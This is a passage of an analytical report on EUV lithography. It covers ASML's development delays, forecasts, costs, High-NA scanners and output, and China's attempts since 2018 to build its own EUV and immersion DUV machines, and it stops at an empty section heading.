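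The choice of end point matters less here because the fifth milestone (chips on sale) and the sixth (volume output) almost coincided. ASML's *History* dates high-volume manufacturing from the beginning of 2020, and ASML shipped 26 EUV scanners in 2019. The two milestones fell so close together because the light source had delayed everything else. By the time it was strong enough, ASML had been shipping EUV machines for over a decade and had its suppliers in place. A builder that solved its problems in a different order could sell its first chips years before it could make dozens of scanners a year.

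### How late the forecasts were

Companies and laboratories announced target dates all along the way. The table sets the wait they expected beside the wait that followed.

| Forecast made | What would be ready | Target | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | EUV LLC: a machine fit for chip factories | 2004 | 7 years | 16 years |
| About 2001 | Sandia: processors made with EUV | 2005 or 2006 | 4 to 5 years | 18 years |
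| 2003 | Chip industry: EUV in production | 2009 | 6 years | 16 years |
| 2006 | ASML: pre-production machines | 2009 at the earliest | 3 years | 4 years |
| January 2014 | ASML: 125 wafers an hour | 2015 | Up to 2 years | 3.5 years |
| November 2016 | ASML: chips from customers' production lines | 2018 | Up to 2 years | 2 to 3 years |

The first row ends in 2013, when ASML shipped the first scanner it intended for production. Customers could not yet run that scanner economically, and the wait would be 22 years if the row ended in 2019 instead. The last forecast comes from ASML (2016). Its error may be smaller than it looks, because chips leave a production line some months before phones containing them go on sale.

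EUV took two to four times as long as the three forecasts made by 2003 had predicted. The predicted time remaining also hardly shrank over those years. EUV LLC's target was seven years away in 1997, and the industry's target was still six years away in 2003, after the laboratories had built a complete test machine.

ASML's 2006 forecast was much better, and also better than its 2014 forecast. In 2006 ASML was predicting when it could ship a machine, which depended mainly on its own engineers and suppliers. The throughput it forecast in 2014 required a light source several times stronger than any that existed. Over the course of EUV's development, dates for economic production slipped by a decade, compared with about a year for delivery dates.

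Some of the optimism was probably tactical, because EUV LLC needed members and ASML needed orders, and a forecast of 2019 would have attracted few of either. But Benschop has admitted that his own early forecast was naive, which suggests that the engineers largely believed their dates.

### Five causes of the delay

The middle column below divides the 33 years according to what held the work back most at each stage. The right-hand column is a judgment about how long the same work would have taken a funder with ample money, no interest in quick profit and the determination to continue.

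| Cause | Years it took | Years still needed (judgment) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research on mirrors, coatings and a first scanner | 9 (between 1986 and 2001) | 6 to 9 |
| Funding gaps | 6 (between 1986 and 2001) | 0 to 2 |
| Weak demand while DUV sufficed | 5 (2001 to 2006) | 2 to 4 |
| Trial and error on the light source | 11 (2006 to 2017) | 5 to 8 |
| Building up suppliers and chipmakers' processes | 2 (2017 to 2019) | 1 to 2 |
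| Total | 33 | 14 to 25 |

**Basic research** was mostly unavoidable. Polishers had to shape each mirror, measure it, correct it and measure it again, and the measuring methods had to improve along with the mirrors. More money could have paid for several polishing methods at once, but each would still have needed repeated correction. The lower figure of six years includes four for the test stand, which is how long the laboratories took after signing with EUV LLC, and two for the mirrors and coatings they already had when they signed.

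The six years lost to **funding gaps** are the easiest to remove. Five fell between 1986, when reviewers rejected the Bell Labs proposal, and 1991, when DARPA's lithography programme began. The sixth was the interruption after the Department of Energy withdrew. Up to two of the six years might still have been needed, because lasers, computers and measuring instruments were improving in the meantime, and a crash programme in 1986 would have had to develop some of those improvements itself.

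**Weak demand** caused a delay that is harder to separate from the technical work. A source quoted by VerWey says ASML gave its prototype "a small group of people and modest resources", while ASML and its rivals concentrated on immersion DUV. The group still had to design a scanner with six projection mirrors and a much wider aperture than the test stand's, which seems to require at least two to four years. Immersion also helped EUV, because its profits paid for much of ASML's research. A state that can do without profits would gain more from removing this delay than ASML could have.

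**The light source** took the most time, and its range is the least certain. After choosing tin and a carbon dioxide laser in 2006, Cymer needed seven years to reach 50 watts. Once ASML owned the company, the source went from 50 to 250 watts in less than four years. The later team had seven years of results to build on, including the pre-pulse, so the faster progress doesn't by itself show that money had been the constraint.

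Some of the source work could have run in parallel, with separate teams testing tin cylinders, tapes, sprays and droplets. Other problems appeared only after earlier progress. The stray light that held the San Diego team at 80 watts became disabling only once the amplifiers were strong enough. Lifetimes also had to be tested in real time. By 2018 a collector took more than a month of continuous firing to wear out, and engineers had to see how one design failed before they could improve the next.

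**Suppliers** waited for orders. ASML shipped only about three EUV scanners a year from 2013 to 2016. According to its company history, the turning point came in 2016, when customers began to order the next model in batches. A funder could have guaranteed those orders earlier, but suppliers still could not have tooled up for parts whose design was changing, and chipmakers still needed working machines to develop their masks and processes.

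The total of 14 to 25 years assumes the jobs were done one after another. Work on the source could have run alongside work on the research machine, saving another two years at the low end and four at the high end. That shortens the total to about 12 to 21 years, so a determined funder could have removed about 12 to 21 of the 33 years.

The larger figure includes some years that could be removed only in hindsight, because a funder in the 1980s did not know that EUV would win. SEMATECH's experts ranked it fourth as late as 1997, and a government following their advice would have spent its money on X-ray proximity lithography, as IBM, NTT and Canon did.

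### What EUV cost

No single account covers all the spending. The largest reported sums also differ in kind:

| Payer | Reported sum | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | More than €6 billion over 17 years | EUV research and development |
| EUV LLC's members | About $250 million | Research at the national laboratories |
| Intel | $200 million, approved in 1992 | Its own EUV research |
| DARPA | $1 billion over 14 years | Advanced lithography of all kinds |
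| Intel, Samsung and TSMC | $6 billion, committed in 2012 | Mostly shares in ASML |
| ASML | $2.5 billion, offered in 2012 | Cymer, which also made DUV light sources |

The rows add up to more than $16 billion, but that total is misleading. Any part of the customers' $6 billion that funded research may already be counted in ASML's own figure, and the price of Cymer covered a whole operating business.

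Research alone cost about $7 billion. That total combines MIT Technology Review's figure of $6.5 billion for ASML with spending by EUV LLC and Intel. The EUV LLC and Intel amounts may overlap, since some of Intel's $200 million could have gone to the laboratories. Including all of DARPA's programme raises the total to $8 billion.

This is a minimum, because it leaves out:

- the Department of Energy's programme before 1997, and Japanese and European public money
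- Canon's and Nikon's programmes
- what Zeiss, Trumpf, Cymer and other suppliers spent themselves
- the work of mask and resist makers
- the chipmakers' own costs for test wafers, engineers and factory space

If these together spent between half and one and a half times as much as ASML, the full cost was roughly $10 to $18 billion. That is a guess, and it adds up spending from different decades without adjusting for inflation.

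Early estimates put EUV LLC's budget at about $60 million a year, according to VerWey. ASML later spent an average of about six times as much per year on EUV. ASML's *Financial performance* records research and development costs of €4.7 billion across all products in 2025. At that rate, the company would spend its 17-year EUV budget in about 15 months. EUV was expensive for the firms that paid for it, but a large government could have afforded it many times over, and the size of the bill does not explain the long delays.

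### High-NA EUV as a second case

ASML has since developed another generation of EUV scanner, which offers a rare comparison: the same builder, with experience, money and suppliers. High-NA EUV keeps the 13.5 nm wavelength but widens the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. At the same k1, the finest line shrinks in proportion:

13 nm × 0.33 / 0.55 ≈ 8 nm

A chipmaker can then print in one exposure what would otherwise take several. ASML (2026) said in April that customers had described going from three EUV masks to one, and from 100 process steps to ten.

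| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2013 | Research begins |
| November 2016 | ASML and Zeiss announce the start of work on the optics |
| 2018 | Intel orders the first machine |
| December 2023 | ASML ships the first modules to Intel |
| April 2024 | Intel finishes installing them and starts calibration |
| December 2025 | A faster second model passes Intel's acceptance tests |
| July 2026 | Intel is selling processors with some layers printed on High-NA machines |

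The starting date of 2013 follows from *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024), which says the first shipment came "after a decade of R&D". Counted from the 2016 announcement, the machine took seven years to ship and nearly ten to reach products. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports Intel's confirmation that the chips in these products were in notebooks on their way to customers, and puts the price of a scanner at $380 million. *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (Killian, 2025) reports the acceptance tests.

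Most of the High-NA machine was not new. SemiWiki reports that it has the same laser source and wafer modules as ASML's latest standard scanner, and that the optics were the major development. Even so, ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV* (2024) puts the company's effort at about ten million hours. At 1,700 hours a year, that is nearly 6,000 person-years, or more than 800 people working full time for seven years.

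The mirrors had to be about ten times smoother than before. If one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. No existing instrument could check this, so Zeiss and ASML developed a measuring machine at the same time as the optics. It weighs 150 tons and holds the mirrors in vacuum chambers about five metres across. The projection optics have more than 40,000 parts.

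ASML's support for Zeiss went mainly toward production. In 2016 it promised €540 million for capital spending and the supply chain, on top of the €220 million for research.

The partners kept much closer to their schedule than they had the first time. They had promised the new optics for the first few years of the 2020s and delivered them in 2023. ASML (2022) expected production use to begin in 2025, and it began by July 2026, six to eighteen months late. The two firms also saved time by shipping Intel's machine in pieces and assembling it within a few weeks of ASML's own.

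High-NA took about two and a half years from the first delivery to chips on sale, compared with nine for the first EUV generation. High-NA had new optics, but the light source, resists, masks and factory experience already existed. The difference supports the view that developing these caused most of the delay after 2010.

Ten years may still be longer than an experienced builder needs, because nobody was in a great hurry. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has qualified the same layers for both High-NA and 0.33-NA scanners, so it could have sold these processors without High-NA. High-NA optics are also harder to make than those of a 0.33-NA machine. On the other hand, Zeiss started with staff who had already made several generations of EUV mirrors, and ASML started with a working light source.

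High-NA has also not reached volume output. ASML (2026) reports that Intel had processed more than a million wafers on its High-NA machines by September 2026, but this includes tests and research. With today's six-inch masks, the scanner prints only half the usual field, so designers must fit a chip into that space or join two exposures. The industry is still preparing larger masks. ASML recognised sales of only two High-NA machines in 2024 and four in 2025. AnandTech's *ASML High-NA Development Update* had reported that the company's then chief executive was discussing a capacity of about 20 with suppliers.

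### Output since 2019

Sales of the standard machine have grown considerably. ASML sold 44 standard scanners and four High-NA ones in 2025, so the count for that year appears as either 44 or 48.

| Year | Standard EUV scanners | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | Shipped |
| 2020 | About 30 | Calculated from the 100th shipment that December |
| 2024 | 42 | Recognised in sales |
| 2025 | 44 | Recognised in sales |
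| 2026 | About 65 | ASML's forecast in July 2026 |
| 2027 | About 85 | ASML's plan for 30% more capacity |
| 2028 | About 110 | A further 30%, under study in July 2026 |

ASML revised these plans upwards during 2026. In April it expected at least 60 standard machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised the 2026 figure to about 65 and already had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the extra 30% in 2028 (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers were asking about orders for 2030.

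Machine counts understate the growth, since each scanner also does more. The model that made up most sales in 2025 exposes 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, as ASML's finance chief explained in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. An improvement in 2026 raised this to 230. Multiplying machines by speed gives a rough measure of the capacity added each year:

- 2019: 26 × 170 ≈ 4,400 wafers an hour, at most
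- 2026: 65 × 230 ≈ 15,000 wafers an hour

Capacity added per year therefore rose about 3.4-fold, while the number of machines rose 2.5-fold. ASML expects to reach 330 wafers an hour by 2031, using a 1,000-watt source it demonstrated in early 2026. If a rival took until 2031 to match today's scanner, its machine would be about 30% slower than ASML's.

The jump from 44 to about 65 machines in one year shows how fast an established supply chain can expand when customers commit early. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that ASML is raising output without new clean rooms, so floor space does not seem to be the limit. Fouquet credited suppliers, manufacturing and the teams that install machines at customers' plants, and any of these could limit how fast output grows. Trumpf's laser factory, for example, was built to make up to 50 lasers a year, so the plan for 65 scanners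 required more than its original capacity.

Zeiss is the most likely bottleneck, though the evidence is indirect. According to a post on longform.social that cites ASML's annual report, ASML's loans to Zeiss rose from €1.4 billion at the end of 2024 to €1.9 billion at the end of 2025. The new agreements are meant to finance Zeiss's capital spending. According to the same post, ASML considers second suppliers for its unique EUV parts economically infeasible. That would make lending to Zeiss ASML's quickest way to get more mirrors.

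## 2018 to 2026: China's attempt to build its own machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV scanner to a Chinese factory. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered one in 2018, shortly before volume production began elsewhere, but never received it. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China. The block took effect in 2019 (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). China then stepped up its efforts to build the machines itself.

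### Export controls and the state programme

Without EUV, Chinese chipmakers had to rely on DUV, and later controls restricted that too. The United States imposed broad rules on chipmaking technology in 2022. The Dutch government restricted ASML's more advanced DUV machines from September 2023, and late that year it partly revoked a licence to ship two DUV models to China. In Washington, backers of the MATCH Act want allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

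Chinese firms had time to stock up on DUV machines before the export controls took effect. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's much-publicised 7 nm chips to ASML machines that chipmakers bought before the controls. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. ASML is still allowed to sell its less advanced DUV models to China, and it earned about 16% of its revenue there in the first half of 2026.

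China had named lithography a strategic technology well before 2019, but the political push intensified that year. In May, after the United States placed sanctions on the electronics company Huawei, President Xi Jinping declared the start of a "new Long March", according to *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026). The same year, China began recruiting chip experts who worked abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home, according to policy documents that Reuters reviewed. State media say that Ding Xuexiang, a close ally of Xi, runs the country's semiconductor strategy.

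It is unclear how much of the state's money goes to EUV. CSIS mentions an announcement that China would invest $43 billion in developing it, two to four times the rough estimate of what EUV cost the first time. However, that sum is close to the 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in the third national chip fund, which supports chip manufacturing and equipment in general. If the announcement refers to that fund, EUV's share is probably much smaller than $43 billion.

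### The Shenzhen prototype

Most of what outsiders know about the EUV project comes from a Reuters investigation of December 2025. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the project said that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype was producing EUV light and the team was testing it, but it had not made any working chips. After trying and failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor.

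Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's own. The two people thought this would have been nearly impossible without such recruits, some of whom were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. One recruit received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. Another person independently confirmed the false identity cards. Two current ASML employees of Chinese nationality told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

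The prototype also depends on foreign parts. The two people said the project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. One of them and another source said the prototype uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

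Public records support part of this account. Reuters found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. This was probably DUV equipment, since ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. A DUV machine could supply stages, sensors and electronics, but not multilayer mirrors or a tin source.

About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera above each desk records the work, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus. This is a sensible way to learn how parts fit together, but it helps less with parts whose quality depends on how they were made, such as a mirror polished to within a fraction of an atom's width.

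The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on its progress. Employees on Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week. Huawei also keeps the teams apart, and one source said the teams do not know what the others are working on. This secrecy could slow the work. ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf shared their work with each other, because many of the hardest faults arose where one company's part met another's.

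The two people said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those made by Zeiss. One of them said the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP) got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start operating in early 2025. The optics still needed considerable refinement. In March 2025, CIOMP was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

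Reuters gives no figures for the accuracy or reflectivity of the mirrors, so the size of the gap cannot be determined. Nikon's research scanner printed 22 nm lines before Nikon gave up, and the Shenzhen team has not shown similar results.

Chinese media had published a partly similar account in March 2025, which Asia Times summarised that December. According to those reports, Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen. The reports described the Harbin Institute of Technology as responsible for the light source, the Changchun institute for the optics and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) for assembly, with Huawei and the equipment maker SiCarrier coordinating more than 3,000 researchers. It isn't clear whether the two accounts describe the same machine.

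Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government answered Reuters' questions. The *Global Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, complained about the unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed. The best official evidence came in September 2026, when Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV. He did not mention a prototype. Huawei itself published a summary of his remarks, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

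### Where the prototype stands

The Shenzhen machine has passed the first of the six milestones, and its position on the next two is uncertain:

| Milestone | Shenzhen prototype | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light | Reached by early 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| First image | Unknown | They described light passing through the optics, but no printed pattern |
| Research machine | Perhaps partly reached | They called it crude but good enough for testing |
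| Pre-production machine | Not reached | No working chips by December 2025 |
| Chips on sale | Not reached | Yu said in September 2026 that China still relied on DUV |
| Volume output | Not reached | As above |

A machine that sends EUV light through a full set of optics has very likely printed something in resist, since that is the obvious way to test it. But a research machine also has to let engineers try out masks, resists and exposures, and a crude prototype may do that poorly. In July 2026 Reuters still described the prototype as years from production.

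The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. For both dates, a "working chip" could mean a test chip or one that a company can sell. ASML's research machine in Albany printed test chips about two years after it shipped, but EUV-made chips didn't go on sale until 11 years after that.

ASML's record suggests that China could meet the target within three to five years of finishing its prototype if the target means only test chips. A laboratory could make those with a machine that exposes a few wafers a day and breaks down every week. If the target means chips on sale, China would have to do in three to five years what took ASML 13.

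The prototype also fails the test of independent EUV capability, because it was built with salvaged parts. Engineers can learn a great deal from it, but they can't build dozens of copies from second-hand parts. One of Reuters' sources said China's eventual aim was to make advanced chips on "entirely China-made" machines.

### The American suspicion of June 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives that the government believed one of their EUV machines could be operating in China. That would be a much simpler explanation for Chinese progress.

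ASML denied ever sending China an EUV machine, or any part or equipment made specially for one. According to Gore-Langton, the company also argued that such a large machine, which needs constant servicing, could hardly be moved, let alone run, without ASML noticing. ASML added that it builds them only in small numbers.

The US government has published no evidence. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment, but they refused to show Bloomberg proof because the information was sensitive. US officials had raised similar suspicions before, also without evidence. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea because the machines need extensive installation, calibration and support.

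ASML's argument is persuasive for a complete, working scanner, because a stolen machine would need collectors, droplet generators and software support, all of which come from ASML or its suppliers. The argument is weaker for parts. ASML's denial covers what ASML itself shipped, and Reuters' sources described parts that reached China through resellers, so both accounts can be true.

A smuggled scanner would let Chinese engineers measure parts that they currently have to work out from memory and documents, but it would not give China the ability to make more scanners. ASML has already had trouble keeping its knowledge secret. A US court ruled in 2018 that a competitor set up by former staff had stolen company secrets, and Reuters describes an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer, probably in the same case. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing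 with state support, according to court documents.

### Lin Nan's experiments

More is publicly known about China's light sources than about its prototype, because some of the researchers publish papers and companies want customers. The best-known researcher is Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021 and then joined the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. Reuters calls Lin ASML's former head of light source technology, while Asia Times says Lin was a scientist at ASML Research. Lin's team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Lin moved to Beihang University in October 2025, and Asia Times found no public evidence of a connection with the Shenzhen laboratory.

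In a paper published in March 2025, Lin's team reported turning 3.42% of a laser's energy into EUV light by firing it at molten tin. This was slightly better than the 3.2% that ARCNL, a Dutch research centre that works with ASML, achieved in a comparable experiment in 2019. The team thinks 6% is possible in theory. ASML's production sources went from 2.5% in 2013 to 6% in 2017, so the experiment's efficiency falls between the two.

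The team used a solid-state laser with a wavelength of about one micrometre, rather than the carbon dioxide laser in ASML's source. China already has a strong solid-state laser industry, and a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times argues that this route also avoids patents on carbon dioxide systems. But a good conversion figure says little about power. The laser in the experiment delivered up to 600 millijoules per pulse. A factory source fires 50,000 pulses a second, and at that energy it would need:

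0.6 J × 50,000 per second = 30 kW

ASML's 250-watt source needed 21.5 kilowatts of laser light on the tin. A smaller pulse could be enough for a Chinese source too, but the laser would still have to run at tens of kilowatts, day and night, with a stable beam. Cymer and ASML spent years on this problem. The experiment also did not have to keep a collector clean for months.

Chinese media have reported that a group under Zhao Yongpeng at Harbin reached about 100 watts with a different method that uses an electric discharge. That figure may not measure light delivered to a scanner.

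### Langdao Silex's 15 watts

By October 2026, Langdao Silex, a two-year-old Shanghai start-up, had displayed a prototype EUV source at the China International Industry Fair. The company said that 90% of the source's components came from China, and its staff estimated that mass production was three to five years away. Its product page lists a low-power source, the FlintNano LPP-OXXO, but EconoTimes could not verify that this was the model on display (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026).

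The specifications, from that product page and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), are:

- EUV output: more than 15 watts
- Drive laser: 1,000 watts
- Conversion to EUV: more than 2%
- Continuous operation: more than 100 hours
- Plasma stability: 3%

All of these are company figures. Taken at face value, 15 watts lies between the 10 watts that ASML's customers had in 2011 and the 40 watts of early 2013, which would put Langdao about 14 years behind ASML. With ASML's optics and stages, the throughput formula for a 20-millijoule dose gives:

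16.5 J / (15 W × 0.0044) + 10.5 s ≈ 260 s, or 14 wafers an hour

But the figure of 15 watts probably doesn't measure the same thing as ASML's. ASML counts the light that its source delivers to the scanner, and only 22 to 28% of the EUV light from its plasma got that far between 2011 and 2017. Langdao's own numbers give:

- EUV light at the plasma: 1,000 W × 2% = 20 W
- Light delivered to a scanner, if a quarter gets through: 20 W × 0.25 = 5 W

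To get 15 watts to the scanner, Langdao would need to deliver three-quarters of its light, or convert about 6% of the laser's energy to EUV, as ASML did in 2017. Langdao may have reached 6%, since it gives only a minimum for conversion, but it would then have good reason to advertise the figure. At 5 watts, the same formula gives about five wafers an hour, the speed of ASML's research machines. Five watts is still enough light for experiments with resists and masks.

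The hundred-hour running time is also far short of the 780 hours that ASML's droplet generators averaged in 2017, at much higher power. Langdao is developing a more powerful model, which HardverFokusz.hu reports has passed the proof-of-principle stage. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the main engineering problems left are power and long-term stability.

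ASML's record is a reason for caution about the estimate of three to five years. Cymer was promoting a 30-watt source in 2007, twice the power Langdao lists now, and volume production began 12 years later. ASML and Cymer took about six years to get from 10 watts at customers' sites to 250 watts at ASML. Langdao's staff were also talking about mass-producing the source, which a buyer would then have to fit to a scanner. The estimate is easier to believe if the product is a modest source for research or mask inspection, which need much less power than chip production.

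钛媒体's *厚度决定速度* attributes Langdao's ability to build an EUV source within two years to a supply chain that others had spent decades building, with collectors and coatings from the Changchun institute's network and vacuum systems and pumps from other Chinese firms. This is a good argument, and it means that Langdao spent those two years on assembly rather than development. The article also calls the prototype the first Chinese source in which all the core parts worked together. If Reuters' account is right, the Shenzhen laboratory did this more than a year earlier, so Langdao's source may only be the first shown publicly.

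China also has reasons to announce a prototype early. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that China wants to show that export controls are pointless and should end. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said that China's state-backed projects have to show results and that publicity helps to attract money. Ahn added that Esol, a Korean company, could truthfully say it had developed an EUV source by a different method and printed a pattern with it, though this would mean little for commercial chips.

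### Chinese DUV as a test of catching up

China has been trying to build DUV machines for much longer, and they are far easier to make because they need neither multilayer mirrors nor a tin source. Immersion DUV scanners have been on sale since 2006. The time China takes to match them is a useful but imperfect guide to how it might fare with EUV.

China's early record is poor. SMEE has been working on lithography machines since 2002, but more than two decades later, CSIS found that the company made only some DUV machines and i-line tools, an older type that uses longer-wavelength light to make less advanced chips. Even in i-line, its best market, SMEE had only 4% of world sales. Ahn recalled the excitement a few years earlier when China said it had developed a 193 nm machine, but had yet to hear of anyone using it for mass production.

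Lack of skill only partly explains SMEE's slow progress from 2002 to 2019. Until the export controls, Chinese chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML, and trying out an unproven one would have ruined wafers. SMEE therefore had few customers to find faults in its machines. Weak demand had delayed EUV in much the same way while immersion DUV was good enough. Since SMEE lacked committed buyers in those years, a state that forces its factories to cooperate could do better.

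Huawei now supplies much of that pressure. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* (2026) describes how Huawei invests in lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, compared Huawei's role to project management and said a prototype achieves nothing unless thousands of suppliers and customers move together. Lin also argued that American restrictions could speed China up by pushing its chipmakers to work with local toolmakers. The stockpiles of ASML machines weaken this effect for now, because a factory with three years' supply can still make its products on the reliable ASML machines and use the Chinese ones for tests.

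The most advanced Chinese machine that outsiders know much about comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company linked to SiCarrier. SMIC began testing a prototype in 2025. It is meant for the 28 nm node, but SMIC is using multipatterning to try to reach 7 nm with it. Huawei is also testing the machine on its own lines. Two people told the *Financial Times* that the machine's projection lenses come from Zeiss. Zeiss said it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry insiders said such lenses were available second-hand in China.

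News outlets reported in July 2026 that China had started series production of immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with seven billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. Reuters' single unnamed source said the company had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Corporate records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

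The news site The Information, citing two people, reported a plan to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The *Financial Times* later wrote that Yuliangsheng expected to build 12 in 2026. The two counts may overlap, because it is unclear whether Yuliangsheng still works separately from Aishengna. China's planned output for 2026 could therefore range from 12 machines, if Yuliangsheng's total includes Aishengna's, to about 17 if it doesn't.

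"Production" can mean several things here, and the evidence thins out quickly:

| Stage | What sources report for Chinese immersion machines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines built | About 5 or 12 planned for 2026, and about 20 for 2027 | Unnamed people and a company's expectation |
| Machines in factories | SMIC and Huawei are testing Yuliangsheng's machine; Aishengna's first five may have arrived | Unnamed people and a trade publication |
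| Chips at good yield | None | SMIC and others still use ASML machines for production |

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that five machines have already arrived and that chipmakers have started to validate them. A day earlier, Reuters' source was more cautious, saying that the machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan also distinguished between finishing machines and proving that they work in production. A factory needs machines that are accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers, and finishing a handful does not show that they are.

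The July news shows that China could start building immersion machines sooner than many had assumed. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents it as an embarrassment for forecasters who had recently expected commercial-scale Chinese machines no earlier than the mid-2030s, but five machines on trial are far short of commercial scale.

The planned numbers are small too. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares five Chinese machines a year with ASML's 130. Twenty machines a year would be about 15% of ASML's number, and Bank of America estimated that China would reduce ASML's revenue by only 2.4% even if it met its full 2027 target. ASML sold 54 immersion scanners in 2008, two years after they went on the market, but it already had a supply chain and customers who trusted it.

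SMEE still shows machines under its own name, although Aishengna has reportedly absorbed some of its staff. In November 2026, SMEE presented new systems for making chips and for packaging them. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that SMEE claims more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems are Chinese and that these systems are moving into volume production.

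Langdao uses the same figure of 90%, which can mislead in both cases because the last 10% may include the parts that are hardest to replace. One missing part is enough to stop production. A scanner with a Zeiss lens could easily be 90% Chinese by number of components. James (2026) notes in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion photoresist. A factory that used only Chinese scanners would therefore still need imported chemicals.

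How fast China has caught up in DUV depends on the starting point, as it does for ASML and EUV. Getting machines into factory trials took 24 years counting from SMEE's start in 2002, but only three counting from the founding of Aishengna, which began with experienced teams and a working prototype from elsewhere. The most useful starting point may be 2019, when the state and Huawei became serious about replacing foreign machines. From then, it took seven years to get immersion scanners into factory trials. They are not yet used in production, and at least one design has foreign lenses.

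Seven years of determined work on DUV, the easier technology, brought China roughly to the point where ASML's customers started in 2006. Work on EUV can proceed before DUV is finished, and the Shenzhen team is already doing it. Immersion scanners also give Chinese engineers practice with stages, alignment and control software, which an EUV machine needs too. Those parts would carry over much better than lenses or gas lasers.

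China has trouble with optics and light sources in both DUV and EUV. TNW reports that, out of about a dozen groups of components, Chinese DUV lags mainly in these two. Lin Qingyuan says that building a DUV laser is easy but running it stably at high power is difficult, and the same could be said of Langdao's tin source. Huawei's investment arm and another fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision lens maker that split off from the crystal maker Castech in 2022. The second fund paid about $15 million for 37% of the company in 2023. By comparison, ASML promised Zeiss €760 million in 2016 to develop and produce a single new generation of EUV optics.

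Meanwhile, Huawei is reducing its need for finer lithography. The top models of its Mate 90 phones, launched in October 2026, use processors designed with a method it calls LogicFolding, which shortens the wiring inside a chip. ChinaTechNews.com's *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) describes the method as a way to work around the lack of EUV machines. Huawei expects its chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. If the method achieves even part of that gain, China can wait longer for EUV, but its chipmakers will also have less reason to tolerate an unreliable early scanner.

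## What a second builder can skip and what it must repeat

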